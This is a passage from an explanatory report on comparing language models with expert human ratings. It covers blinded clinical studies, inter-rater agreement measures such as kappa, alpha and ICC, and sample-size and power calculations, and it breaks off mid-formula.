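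*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence for pairs of models. It used model judges to compare outputs from Llama 3 and competing models on traits such as friendliness and formality. From these traits alone, a simple statistical model could identify which language model wrote which output with 80% accuracy. It predicted which output users preferred with only 61% accuracy, which suggests that most of what made the models recognisable had little to do with users' preferences.

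### Blinded experts who rated one model higher

Three clinical studies published in September and October 2026 tested the second ability. In all three, specialists who weren't shown the model names scored answers on a scale instead of choosing between two answers.

*Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia of the hip* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on questions about a condition in which a child's hip joint doesn't form properly. Both models answered 31 questions that parents might ask and 22 based on a Chinese medical guideline. Six paediatric orthopaedic surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5.

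Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two consultants scored each answer on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety, for a total between 4 and 24.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) put 30 questions about care after childbirth to ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3, asking each model every question three times. Three clinical experts scored every answer from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the study used the median score.

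In the table below, the gap is a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Study | What experts scored | Higher average | Lower average | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip dysplasia | Clinical accuracy | DeepSeek-R1, 4.70 | ChatGPT-4o, 3.69 | 25% | <0.001 |
| Hip dysplasia | Match with guideline | DeepSeek-R1, 4.44 | ChatGPT-4o, 3.82 | 16% | <0.001 |
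| Laboratory medicine | Total score | ChatGPT-5.2, 22.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 20.6 | 10% | <0.01 |
| Laboratory medicine | Total score | ChatGPT-5.2, 22.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 21.1 | 7% | <0.01 |
| Laboratory medicine | Total score | Gemini 3 Pro, 21.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 20.6 | 3% | not significant |
| Postpartum care | Completeness | DeepSeek V3, 4.63 | ChatGPT 5.5, 3.99 | 16% | <0.001 |
| Postpartum care | Correctness | ChatGPT 5.5, 4.00 | DeepSeek V3, 3.88 | 3% | 0.002 |

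The hip study found the largest gap, and DeepSeek-R1's average must have been higher on all 31 of the parents' questions. Wang and colleagues divided the questions into four topics and tested each separately. For every topic, the p-value is the smallest their test can give for that number of questions, which happens only when the same model scores higher on all of them. One topic had only five questions, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so its gap could not have been significant even though, at 1.06 points, it was as large as elsewhere.

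The blinding was fairly careful. The surgeons saw plain text, and the prompt limited each answer to five sentences, which removed most clues from layout and reduced those from length. The paper doesn't report asking the surgeons to guess which model wrote each answer, so some may still have recognised a model's style. It's also unclear why DeepSeek-R1 did better. Each model ran with its own default settings, and the records don't show whether either searched the web. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before answering, which ChatGPT-4o doesn't do.

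The laboratory study found smaller gaps and had weaker blinding. Ulutaş and Pekmezci removed model names and distinctive formatting, but labelled the answers "System A", "System B" and "System C". They don't mention changing the labels from case to case. If System A was always the same model, the consultants' early impressions of it could have affected their later scores. The answers also differed in length, with a median of 620 words for ChatGPT-5.2, 720 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 780 for Gemini 3 Pro, and GDPval warns that style can reveal a source. Some of ChatGPT-5.2's lead may therefore reflect what the raters already thought of the model, although it led on all four criteria and gave a fully correct diagnosis in 88 cases, against 84 for Gemini and 82 for DeepSeek.

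In the postpartum study, ChatGPT 5.5 scored higher on correctness and DeepSeek V3 on completeness. Asking the experts only which answer was better could have hidden this split.

The correctness result is much weaker than its p-value suggests. All 90 of ChatGPT's answers received a middle score of 4. The average and spread of DeepSeek's scores imply that 79 of its answers also received a 4 and 11 received a 3. The whole difference therefore comes from one point on each of 11 answers. Zhao and colleagues treated the three answers to each question as independent, but those 11 answers could have come from as few as four questions. The experts also agreed poorly on correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.435 for the three experts' average, and Zhao and colleagues treat such results as exploratory. The gap in completeness scores was five times as large, and the experts agreed better on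 them, at 0.630.

As described, this study's blinding was better than the laboratory study's, because each answer had a random identification number and the experts saw the answers in random order. But the scores from a later stage raise doubts. In that stage, 120 women who had recently given birth rated the models' answers to their own questions. DeepSeek's reported averages for satisfaction and usefulness were both 3.00 with no spread, so every woman must have given it exactly 3 out of 5 on both. ChatGPT's averages were 4.30 and 4.22. It would be very surprising for 120 people to rate answers to different questions identically, and the paper doesn't explain it. The women may have recognised DeepSeek's style, or something may have gone wrong in collecting or processing the scores. The experts' completeness scores for DeepSeek in this stage also averaged 3.00 with no spread, although it had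 led on completeness in the first stage. The large gaps in this stage, including 1.4 points for correctness, therefore deserve little weight.

Blinded experts can detect some differences in quality between models. The most convincing gap, in the hip study, is about one point on a five-point scale, or a quarter of the possible range. The gaps of 7% and 10% in laboratory medicine are plausible but may be partly due to the fixed labels. The 3% gap in correctness is too fragile to show that experts can detect differences that small.

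These studies also don't show how often experts would detect a difference between two models chosen at random. All three are medical, and the hip and postpartum studies compared models of different generations or kinds, which are more likely to differ widely than two current rivals. Researchers are also more likely to write up, and journals to publish, a clear difference than an inconclusive result. Some studies that found no significant difference have been published, such as one on heart bypass counselling and one on watermarked text, but nobody knows how many others were not.

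## How far do experts agree on which output is better?

The tax firm's 12 to 8 result came from one adviser. Suppose a second adviser judges the same 20 pairs and also prefers model A on 12. The advisers could still agree on as few as 4 of the 20 pairs, because they may have preferred A on different prompts. A study has to compare experts' judgements pair by pair to find out whether they prefer the same outputs.

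### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and ICC

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same judgement. For example, if two raters judge 100 pairs with no ties, and both choose A on 45 pairs, both choose B on 25, and split on the other 30, their raw agreement is 70%.

Two raters who paid no attention would also agree sometimes. Suppose the 30 splits go equally in each direction, so that each rater chose A on 60 pairs and B on 40. If both had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both pick A on 36% of pairs and both pick B on 16%, and so agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *PaperArena* (2025), a test of AI systems that answer questions about scientific papers, it is

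κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.375. The raters achieved a little over a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a tie against a win.

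Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the judgements and matched them up at random. In the example these are 0.30 and 0.48, so alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data.

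The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for scores. If an ICC is 0.27, differences between the outputs account for 27% of the variation in scores, and differences between raters and plain inconsistency account for the rest. Some studies report the ICC for one rater's scores and others for the average of several raters, which is more reliable. With *k* raters, the ICC of the average is

*k* × ICC / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC]

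so a single-rater ICC of 0.20 becomes 0.43 when three raters' scores are averaged. The ICC of 0.435 for correctness in the study of care after childbirth was for three experts' average, and corresponds to only about 0.20 for one expert.

Researchers often judge these figures against fixed cut-offs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) call an ICC below 0.40 poor and one of at least 0.75 excellent, and treat an alpha below 0.667 as too low to support conclusions. Such cut-offs make sense when each rating matters, as in a diagnosis. A comparison of two models averages many judgements, so low agreement mainly means that the comparison needs more judgements.

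### Lopsided and bunched judgements

Chance-corrected measures can be low even when raters usually agree, if most judgements favour the same model. Suppose the two raters both choose A on 70 pairs, never both choose B, and disagree on the other 30, with each choosing A on 15 of them. Raw agreement is still 70%. But each rater now chose A on 85 pairs, which raises chance agreement to 74.5% and makes kappa −0.18. Both raters find A better on most pairs, but kappa measures only whether they agree on which pairs are the exceptions.

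Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the choices. If software shuffled the positions and the researcher labels the same judgements "left" and "right", each rater will have chosen the left-hand output about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. A reader therefore needs to know which labels a study used, especially if one model won easily.

Scores that bunch together cause a similar problem for the ICC. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 24 questions from parents. Three specialists, blinded to the models, scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 3. The ICC was a perfect 1.000 for Gemini and GPT-4o, and 0.631 for DeepSeek.

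Gemini's average was 2.96 and its lowest score was 2, so all three specialists must have given a 3 to the same 23 answers and a 2 to the remaining one. The perfect ICC depends on that one answer. If one specialist had given it a 3, the ICC would have fallen to 0.50. If two had, changing only two of the 72 scores, the ICC would have been zero. If all three had, the scores would not have varied and the ICC would have been undefined. Akhund and colleagues acknowledge that the scores had reached the top of the scale.

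In the same study, the ICCs for how easy the answers were to understand rose with the spread of the scores. The standard deviation was 4.9 percentage points for Gemini, 7.0 for DeepSeek and 11.1 for GPT-4o, and the ICCs were 0.446, 0.616 and 0.947 respectively. The specialists may have found Gemini's prose harder to judge, as the paper suggests. But its answers also differed less from one another, so even small disagreements between specialists would make up a large share of the variation.

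In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how several models responded to a user over time. On the main scale, alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores varied. It was below zero for four models whose scores were almost always at the lowest level, even though the raters agreed most often about those four.

High raw agreement can also be misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 310 of 336 multiple-choice items (92%), but alpha was only 0.34. The paper attributes the low alpha to having only three raters, which means a single differing answer has a large effect. Agreement between at least two of three raters is also a very easy standard to meet. When three raters choose between two outputs and ties aren't allowed, at least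 two will always agree, even if they all choose at random.

### Agreement in recent studies

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals whether they preferred a model's work or a human's. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research proposals written by AI systems. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also had people compare AI-written proposals, but the raters were three senior undergraduates, who don't count as experts here.

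Other studies used labels or scores instead of choices between outputs. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) is a company's report on its own search tool, in which three biomedical experts decided whether an answer stated particular claims. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 21 plans for finding lung-cancer biomarkers, measurable signs that a treatment may work. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 answers to mental health questions.

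| Study | What raters judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Model's work or a professional's | Raw agreement, half credit for ties | 70.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Better of two proposals | Raw agreement, half credit for ties | 56.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two proposals | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.238 |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Whether an answer states a claim | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 |
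| Yao and colleagues | Overall quality, 1 to 7 | ICC, one rater | −0.15 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight criteria, 1 to 5 | ICC, one rater | 0.087 to 0.295 |

GDPval's 70.8% looks much higher than the other figures partly because it includes agreement by chance. A grader's judgement counts as 1 for the model, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same output is

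*A* = E[1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|]

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their judgements and E is the average over pairs of graders. Identical judgements get full credit, a tie against a preference gets half, and opposite preferences get none.

Weighted kappa can handle ordered judgements, although Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the three judgements have an order. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used weighted kappa so that 0 and 0.5 would count as closer than 0 and 1. With half credit for ties, two graders who judge at random in the same proportions will agree at least 50% of the time, so GDPval's chance-corrected agreement can be no higher than about 0.42.

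Chance agreement is much higher when one side nearly always wins. If a model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 5% and loses 85%, random judgements in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but higher chance agreement also explains some of the effect. Experts comparing two closely matched models will probably agree less than 70.8% of the time.

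The Ideation Arena figures are harder to explain. Two or more researchers judged 3,888 of the pairs, and Chen and colleagues report both 56.8% raw agreement on overall quality and an alpha of 0.61. Across the full set of judgements, researchers called 10.6% of pairs a draw and divided the rest almost equally between the left-hand and right-hand proposals. Chance agreement was therefore 50.6%, and the chance-corrected figure should be

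(0.568 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506)

which is about 0.13. An alpha of 0.61 would need raw agreement of about 81%. A different way of counting ties can't close the gap, because with these shares of wins and ties, 56.8% agreement gives an alpha of 0.4 at the very most. Unless the pairs with several judgements had a very different mix of results, one of the two figures must be wrong or describe something else, such as scores averaged for each model. The lower figure is more plausible. In small trials with four biologists and four physicists, raw agreement on overall quality was 54% in both fields. The researchers in Ideation Arena therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance on individual pairs, although thousands of such judgements can still produce a stable ranking.

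The undergraduates' alpha of 0.238 is also low, but they did agree when the difference was obvious. Wang and colleagues hid four pairs among the real ones, each with one real proposal and one made from a crude template, and the students picked the real proposal in 11 of 12 judgements. On 60 of the real pairs, a model judge had given the same answer in either order. A clear majority of students preferred one proposal in 39 of these pairs, and their choice matched the model judge's in 34. They had no clear favourite in the other 21. Low overall agreement can therefore come from a mixture of clear cases and near ties.

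Experts also disagree about questions that sound factual. Dorm and Vesterbacka decided in advance to require an alpha of at least 0.80 for agreement on whether an answer stated a claim. Their experts reached 0.53, so they drew no conclusion about whether their model judges were good enough. Alpha ranged from 0.75 for questions on sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure came from only 16 claims. When the labels were summed into one score per answer, the experts' ICC was 0.74, because disagreements about single claims partly cancelled out.

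Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it offered a new way of seeing the problem, and 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for how far it endorsed the user's view.

As Yao and colleagues explain, an ICC can fall below zero in a small sample when the outputs' average scores vary little compared with the raters' disagreements. The negative ICC in the biomarker study therefore doesn't mean that the two experts had opposite views of quality. Their scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while outputs from models with access to a package of research instructions scored only 0.39 points higher than those from models without it. For this reason, Yao and colleagues treat their result as grounds for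 a larger study. A gap smaller than the typical disagreement between two raters can still be real, but 21 outputs are too few to establish it.

Some papers find that a model judge agrees with the average of several experts better than the experts agree with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average rank correlation between pairs of the 16 experts was only 0.158, and the model judge's correlation with the experts' average was much higher. This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than an expert, because averaging 16 people's scores removes much of their individual inconsistency, and almost any sensible rater would match the average more closely than one person's scores. The experts' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to correlate.

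### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement is easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose one output in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability *r*. Both raters are right with probability *r*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *r*)², so they agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²

The formula for one adviser who judges the same pair twice has the same form. If two raters agree with probability *p*, then

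*r* = [1 + √(2*p* − 1)] / 2

GDPval's agreement of 71% gives an *r* of about 0.82, and Ideation Arena's 56.8% gives about 0.68. GDPval gives half credit for ties, but this adds only half a percentage point to the agreement if a tenth of judgements are ties. Two experts who each choose the better output 82% of the time will disagree on almost 3 pairs in 10. A majority of three such experts would be right about 91% of the time.

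But 82% is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that every rater gets the easy 42% of pairs right and guesses on the other 58%. They agree on all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so their agreement is again 71%, but their average accuracy is also only 71%. The formula also doesn't distinguish good raters from bad ones, since an *r* of 0.18 gives the same agreement as 0.82.

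Shared mistakes make the accuracy estimate too high. Suppose that in 20 of the tax firm's 100 pairs, the worse answer uses a deduction limit that changed last year, and both advisers remember only the old limit. They both choose the wrong answer on those 20, and on the other 80 each is independently right 90% of the time. They will agree on about 86% of all pairs, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 92%, although their true accuracy is 72%.

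Raters can agree because they share a false belief or a habit, such as preferring longer answers. When two systems in Ideation Arena had similar ratings, researchers preferred the longer proposal in 55.8% of comparisons on overall quality. The longer proposals may have been better, since more detail can make a plan easier to carry out. But if length itself swayed the researchers, it would have raised their agreement without making their judgements more accurate. High agreement is therefore evidence that raters are responding to the same thing, which may not be quality.

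The model also fails when there is no single better output. If half the advisers in a group want short letters and half want detailed ones, two advisers chosen at random may agree on only 50% of pairs. The formula then gives an *r* of 0.5, as if they were all guessing, even though each adviser would make the same choice every time.

### Noise or different values?

Raters can disagree because of noise, where a tired or uncertain rater would have judged differently on another day, or because of lasting differences in what they value. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise, but it doesn't resolve differences in values. It only gives a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view.

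Repeated judgements help to separate the two. Suppose raters agree with their own earlier judgements 90% of the time but with each other only 70% of the time. If two raters had the same settled view on every pair, their agreement with each other would also be 90%. On a pair where their settled views are opposite, they match only when one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. If their settled views differ on a share *d* of the pairs, then

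0.9(1 − *d*) + 0.1*d* = 0.7

so *d* is 25%. Most of the disagreement is then lasting, and better concentration wouldn't remove it.

Two studies suggest that an expert's judgements can be fairly stable. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a site where researchers vote on AI answers to scientific questions, asked experts to judge the same comparisons again after at least two weeks and found their preferences stable. In the drug-discovery evaluation, raters gave a repeated question the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, but only five questions were repeated. Agreement between raters in that evaluation was more modest on some criteria.

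A stable disagreement can come from a repeated mistake rather than a difference in values. An adviser who remembers last year's deduction limit will give the same wrong judgement on every repeat. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask raters for their reasons. Telling that adviser the new limit will probably change the judgement, but it would not change a preference for shorter letters.

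Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists who rated answers for their study and found evidence that they held different values. All three had attended a 90-minute training session and used the same detailed scoring guide, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They disagreed most about whether the answers were clear enough about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, because she or he thought only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

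Alpha for this criterion was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement. The psychiatrists did differ systematically, but mainly in how strictly they scored. The ICC for the same scores was slightly positive, at 0.087, so they did not tend to rank the answers in opposite orders. Choosing between two answers side by side largely removes differences in strictness, so the low reliability in this study probably overstates how often the psychiatrists would disagree about which answer was better.

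Other differences would remain. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, while another worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not seek help again. If one output were warm but slightly risky and the other cautious but cold, these two could choose differently every time. The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean, than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the average was 0.46. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they will accept and how directive they think an AI should be. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

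More specific instructions could reduce some of this disagreement. If the scoring guide had required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, all three psychiatrists could have applied the rule and their agreement would have risen. But whoever wrote the guide would then have settled the question for them. That is reasonable if the developer has already decided what its product should do, but less reasonable if the study is meant to find out what psychiatrists think.

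Jafari and colleagues object to averaging such judgements because the average may match no expert's view. The objection is strongest when a developer uses the average as a training target. For the tax firm, an average can still be useful. If some of its advisers and clients prefer short letters and others prefer detailed ones, the preference rate estimates how often a new reader from the same group would choose A. The firm might also buy both models if the advisers' individual preference rates showed a clear split.

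## How many prompts and raters does it take to detect a difference?

Experts who often disagree about single pairs can still show which model they prefer overall, if a study collects enough judgements. The tax firm's 20 prompts were enough to detect only a very large gap. The result would be significant only if the adviser preferred the same model on at least 15 of them. If the true preference rate for model A were 60%, only about 13% of studies this size would find a significant difference.

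That 13% is the study's statistical power, the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. With the same 20 prompts, power would be 42% if the true rate were 70%, and 80% if it were 80%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power, and Card and colleagues describe studies below that level as underpowered.

### From a preference rate to a number of pairs

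To plan a better study, the firm would choose the difference it wants to detect and work out how many pairs that takes. Suppose there are *n* independent judgements and no ties. If neither model is better, the observed preference rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value of 50%) of 0.5/√*n*. A result is significant at the 0.05 threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.98/√*n*, from 50%.

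If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n*. It has an 80% chance of landing above the point that is 0.842 standard errors below *p*. The study therefore has 80% power when that point sits exactly on the threshold for significance:

*p* − 0.842·√(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n* = 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (0.98 + 0.842·√(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

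The formula counts only pairs on which the rater has a preference. If a share *t* of all pairs are ties, the study needs *n*/(1 − *t*) pairs in total.

| True preference rate | Pairs needed, no ties | Pairs needed, 20% ties | Pairs needed, 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 59 | 79 |
| 65% | 85 | 107 | 142 |
| 60% | 194 | 243 | 324 |
| 55% | 783 | 979 | 1,305 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. For 90% power, 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula, and the study needs about a third more pairs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether model judges favour their own medical answers, calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations. The formula gives 113. The study used 620 questions, a number that is much easier to reach when models do the rating.

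The formula approximates the distribution of the observed rate with a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on that approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The error is modest for planning, since an exact test on 47 pairs has about 78% power at a true rate of 70%, instead of the 80% the formula gives. But for a study as small as the tax firm's, the exact calculation is safer and just as easy.

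*p* is the hardest number to supply because it is what the study is meant to measure. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In Lee's example, raters prefer one model in 56% of 50 judgements, so a full study would need about 731 judgements for 90% power. But 28 out of 50 is compatible with true rates from about 41% to 70%, so the study could need fewer than 70 judgements or many thousands.

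The firm would be safer planning for the smallest difference that would change its decision. If it would pay extra for A only when advisers preferred A at least 60% of the time, it should plan for 60%, whatever the preference rate in the pilot. The pilot is still useful for estimating how often raters call a tie. If the budget is fixed, the firm can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest difference it can detect. With 80% power, it can detect a true preference rate of about 64% from 100 pairs without ties, and about 56% from 500.

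Some pairs of models differ so much that a small study is enough to detect the difference. Lee analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The data included 34 pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes each. For the median pair, users preferred the stronger model 82% of the time, and 26 votes would be enough to detect that. But six of the pairs were within 10 percentage points of an even split, and a typical pair among these would need about 506 votes. The data was released in 2023 and covered models of very different strength, so two leading models today are probably closer in strength than most of these pairs.

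A study might need fewer prompts if they separate the models more clearly. Lee claims that MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, does this because preferences on it vary less from prompt to prompt. But in the paper's figures, the median gap from an even split is slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in Chatbot Arena (32.1 points). Selecting prompts also changes what the study measures. If the tax firm used only questions on which A and B differ sharply, it would learn little about how often advisers would prefer A on everyday email.

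### Ties and rater mistakes

Ties can be very common when models are similar. In the study of AI companions, GPT-6 Pro could not distinguish 42% of the pairs. Requiring raters to choose removes the ties but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose the adviser prefers A on 48% of pairs, prefers B on 32% and sees no difference on the other 20%. With ties allowed, the adviser prefers A on 60% of the untied pairs, and the firm needs 243 pairs in total. If the firm forbids ties and the adviser guesses on the other 20%, the expected rate falls to 58% and the firm needs 305 pairs. Forbidding ties helps only if the adviser has faint preferences on the pairs that would have been ties. If these also favoured A by 60 to 40, 194 pairs would be enough.

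Mistakes shrink the observed gap just as an adviser's inconsistency does. If A's output is truly better on a share *q* of pairs, and a rater picks the better output with probability *r*, the expected preference rate is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) = 0.5 + 2(*q* − 0.5)(*r* − 0.5)

If *q* is 70% and *r* is 80%, the expected rate is 62%. The firm would need 134 pairs to detect this, compared with 47 if the adviser never made a mistake.

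A majority vote reduces the mistakes. Three raters who are each independently right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. A's expected win rate then rises to about 66%, and 76 pairs are enough. But each pair now takes three ratings, so the total number of ratings rises from 134 to 228. The table below gives the same comparison for other levels of accuracy, with A truly better on 70% of pairs. The 68% row uses the accuracy that raw agreement between the researchers in Ideation Arena would imply.

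| Each rater's accuracy | Pairs with one rating each | Pairs with three ratings each | Total ratings with three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 53 | 159 |
| 80% | 134 | 76 | 228 |
| 68% | 377 | 182 | 546 |

### More prompts or more raters?

In every row, rating many prompts once each takes fewer total ratings than taking a majority vote on fewer prompts. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for finding which of two programs more accurately sorts items into two categories. When the number of human labels is fixed and the labels are sometimes wrong, it is best to collect one label each for as many items as possible, instead of taking the majority of several labels per item.

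This advice assumes that an extra prompt costs little. The tax firm has an inbox full of client questions, so for the firm it does. In other studies the prompts are expensive, and then it can be worth getting several ratings for each. With *N* prompts and *K* independent ratings per prompt, the variance of the average preference is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *N*

where *B* is the variance between prompts, which arises because A really is better on some and worse on others, and *W* is the variance between ratings of the same prompt. As with extra outputs per prompt, extra ratings reduce only the second part. If preparing a prompt and its outputs costs *c* times as much as one rating, the cheapest design has

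*K* = √(*c* × *W*/*B*)

With *q* at 70% and *r* at 80%, *W* is about twice *B*. If a prompt costs the same as a rating, the best *K* is about 1.5, so one or two ratings per prompt are enough. If a prompt costs seven times as much, the best *K* is about 4. GDPval's tasks took several times as long to complete as to judge, so it was reasonable for Patwardhan and colleagues to use three graders per output. However, the same tasks can be used to test many models, which lowers the cost of each prompt per model.

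Some recent research recommends many more ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset tested, and that the smallest adequate budget almost always included more than 10 ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues) had already questioned the habit of collecting only a few. This doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt, because Pandita and colleagues aimed instead to account for disagreement among people. Extra ratings helped most on measures that depend on the full spread of responses. A developer who wants to know whether 10% of psychiatrists would find an answer dangerous needs many psychiatrists to read that answer, but a firm that only wants to know which model advisers prefer on average doesn't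 need many ratings per item.

How many people share the work is also a separate choice from how many ratings each prompt gets. Suppose advisers' true preference rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one adviser judged 10,000 pairs, the firm would have a very precise estimate of that adviser's rate, which could easily be 50% or 70%. With three advisers, the standard error of the average can't fall below 5.8 points, however many prompts they judge. With 20 advisers, the limit is 2.2 points. If the firm can collect only 200 ratings, it will learn more about advisers in general by giving 10 prompts to each of 20 people than by giving all 200 to one.

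### Several answers to the same question

A study can also collect many judgements without having many independent ones. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3 on 15 questions that patients ask after testing positive for high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Each model answered every question three times, producing 45 pairs of answers, and five blinded gynaecologists scored all the answers.

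The main outcome was the share of answers that most of the experts considered free of major error and potential harm. ChatGPT had 42 such answers out of 45 and DeepSeek had 38. The ten failed answers came from only four questions. All three of ChatGPT's failures were on whether a patient with HPV type 16 or 18 needs a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. DeepSeek failed three times on one question and twice on each of two others. A model that gets a guideline wrong once will often get it wrong again, so we learn much less from asking it the same question two more times than from asking it two new questions.

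How much less depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between results for the same question. Lee gives the standard formula for the variance of an average of *m* correlated judgements:

(*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *σ*² is the variance of a single judgement. The *m* judgements are therefore worth only *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If *ρ* is 0, three answers count as three, and if *ρ* is 1 they count as one. GDPval has nine judgements per task for each model. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be worth about 580 independent ones.

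In the HPV study, which compared 45 pairs of answers to 15 questions, the repeated answers added very little precision to the main comparison. ChatGPT's lead was 8.9 percentage points. If the 45 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 22 points. Hao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of questions, keeping each question's answers together, and got an interval from −13.3 to 31.1. Seventeen independent pairs, only two more than the number of questions, would give an interval about that wide.

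Treating the answers as independent can also make a weak result look significant. ChatGPT scored 0.16 points higher than DeepSeek on agreement with medical guidelines. A test that treated the 45 pairs as separate gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the interval based on whole questions ran from −0.01 to 0.33, which includes zero. The result was also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing five criteria. Hao and colleagues say they did not calculate a sample size because they used their complete set of 15 questions. But patients will ask other questions, and 15 is a small sample for judging how the models would answer those.

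The simplest remedy is to average the results for each prompt and analyse one number per prompt. Clustered standard errors do much the same thing without discarding the individual results. They sum the deviations within each prompt before squaring, so errors in the same direction count together instead of appearing to cancel out across the study. According to *evalci*, Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. A threefold increase is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the sample.

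Neither remedy allows for the fact that the same people judge many prompts. A mixed-effects model can handle both. For pairwise comparisons it might take the form

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *β* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

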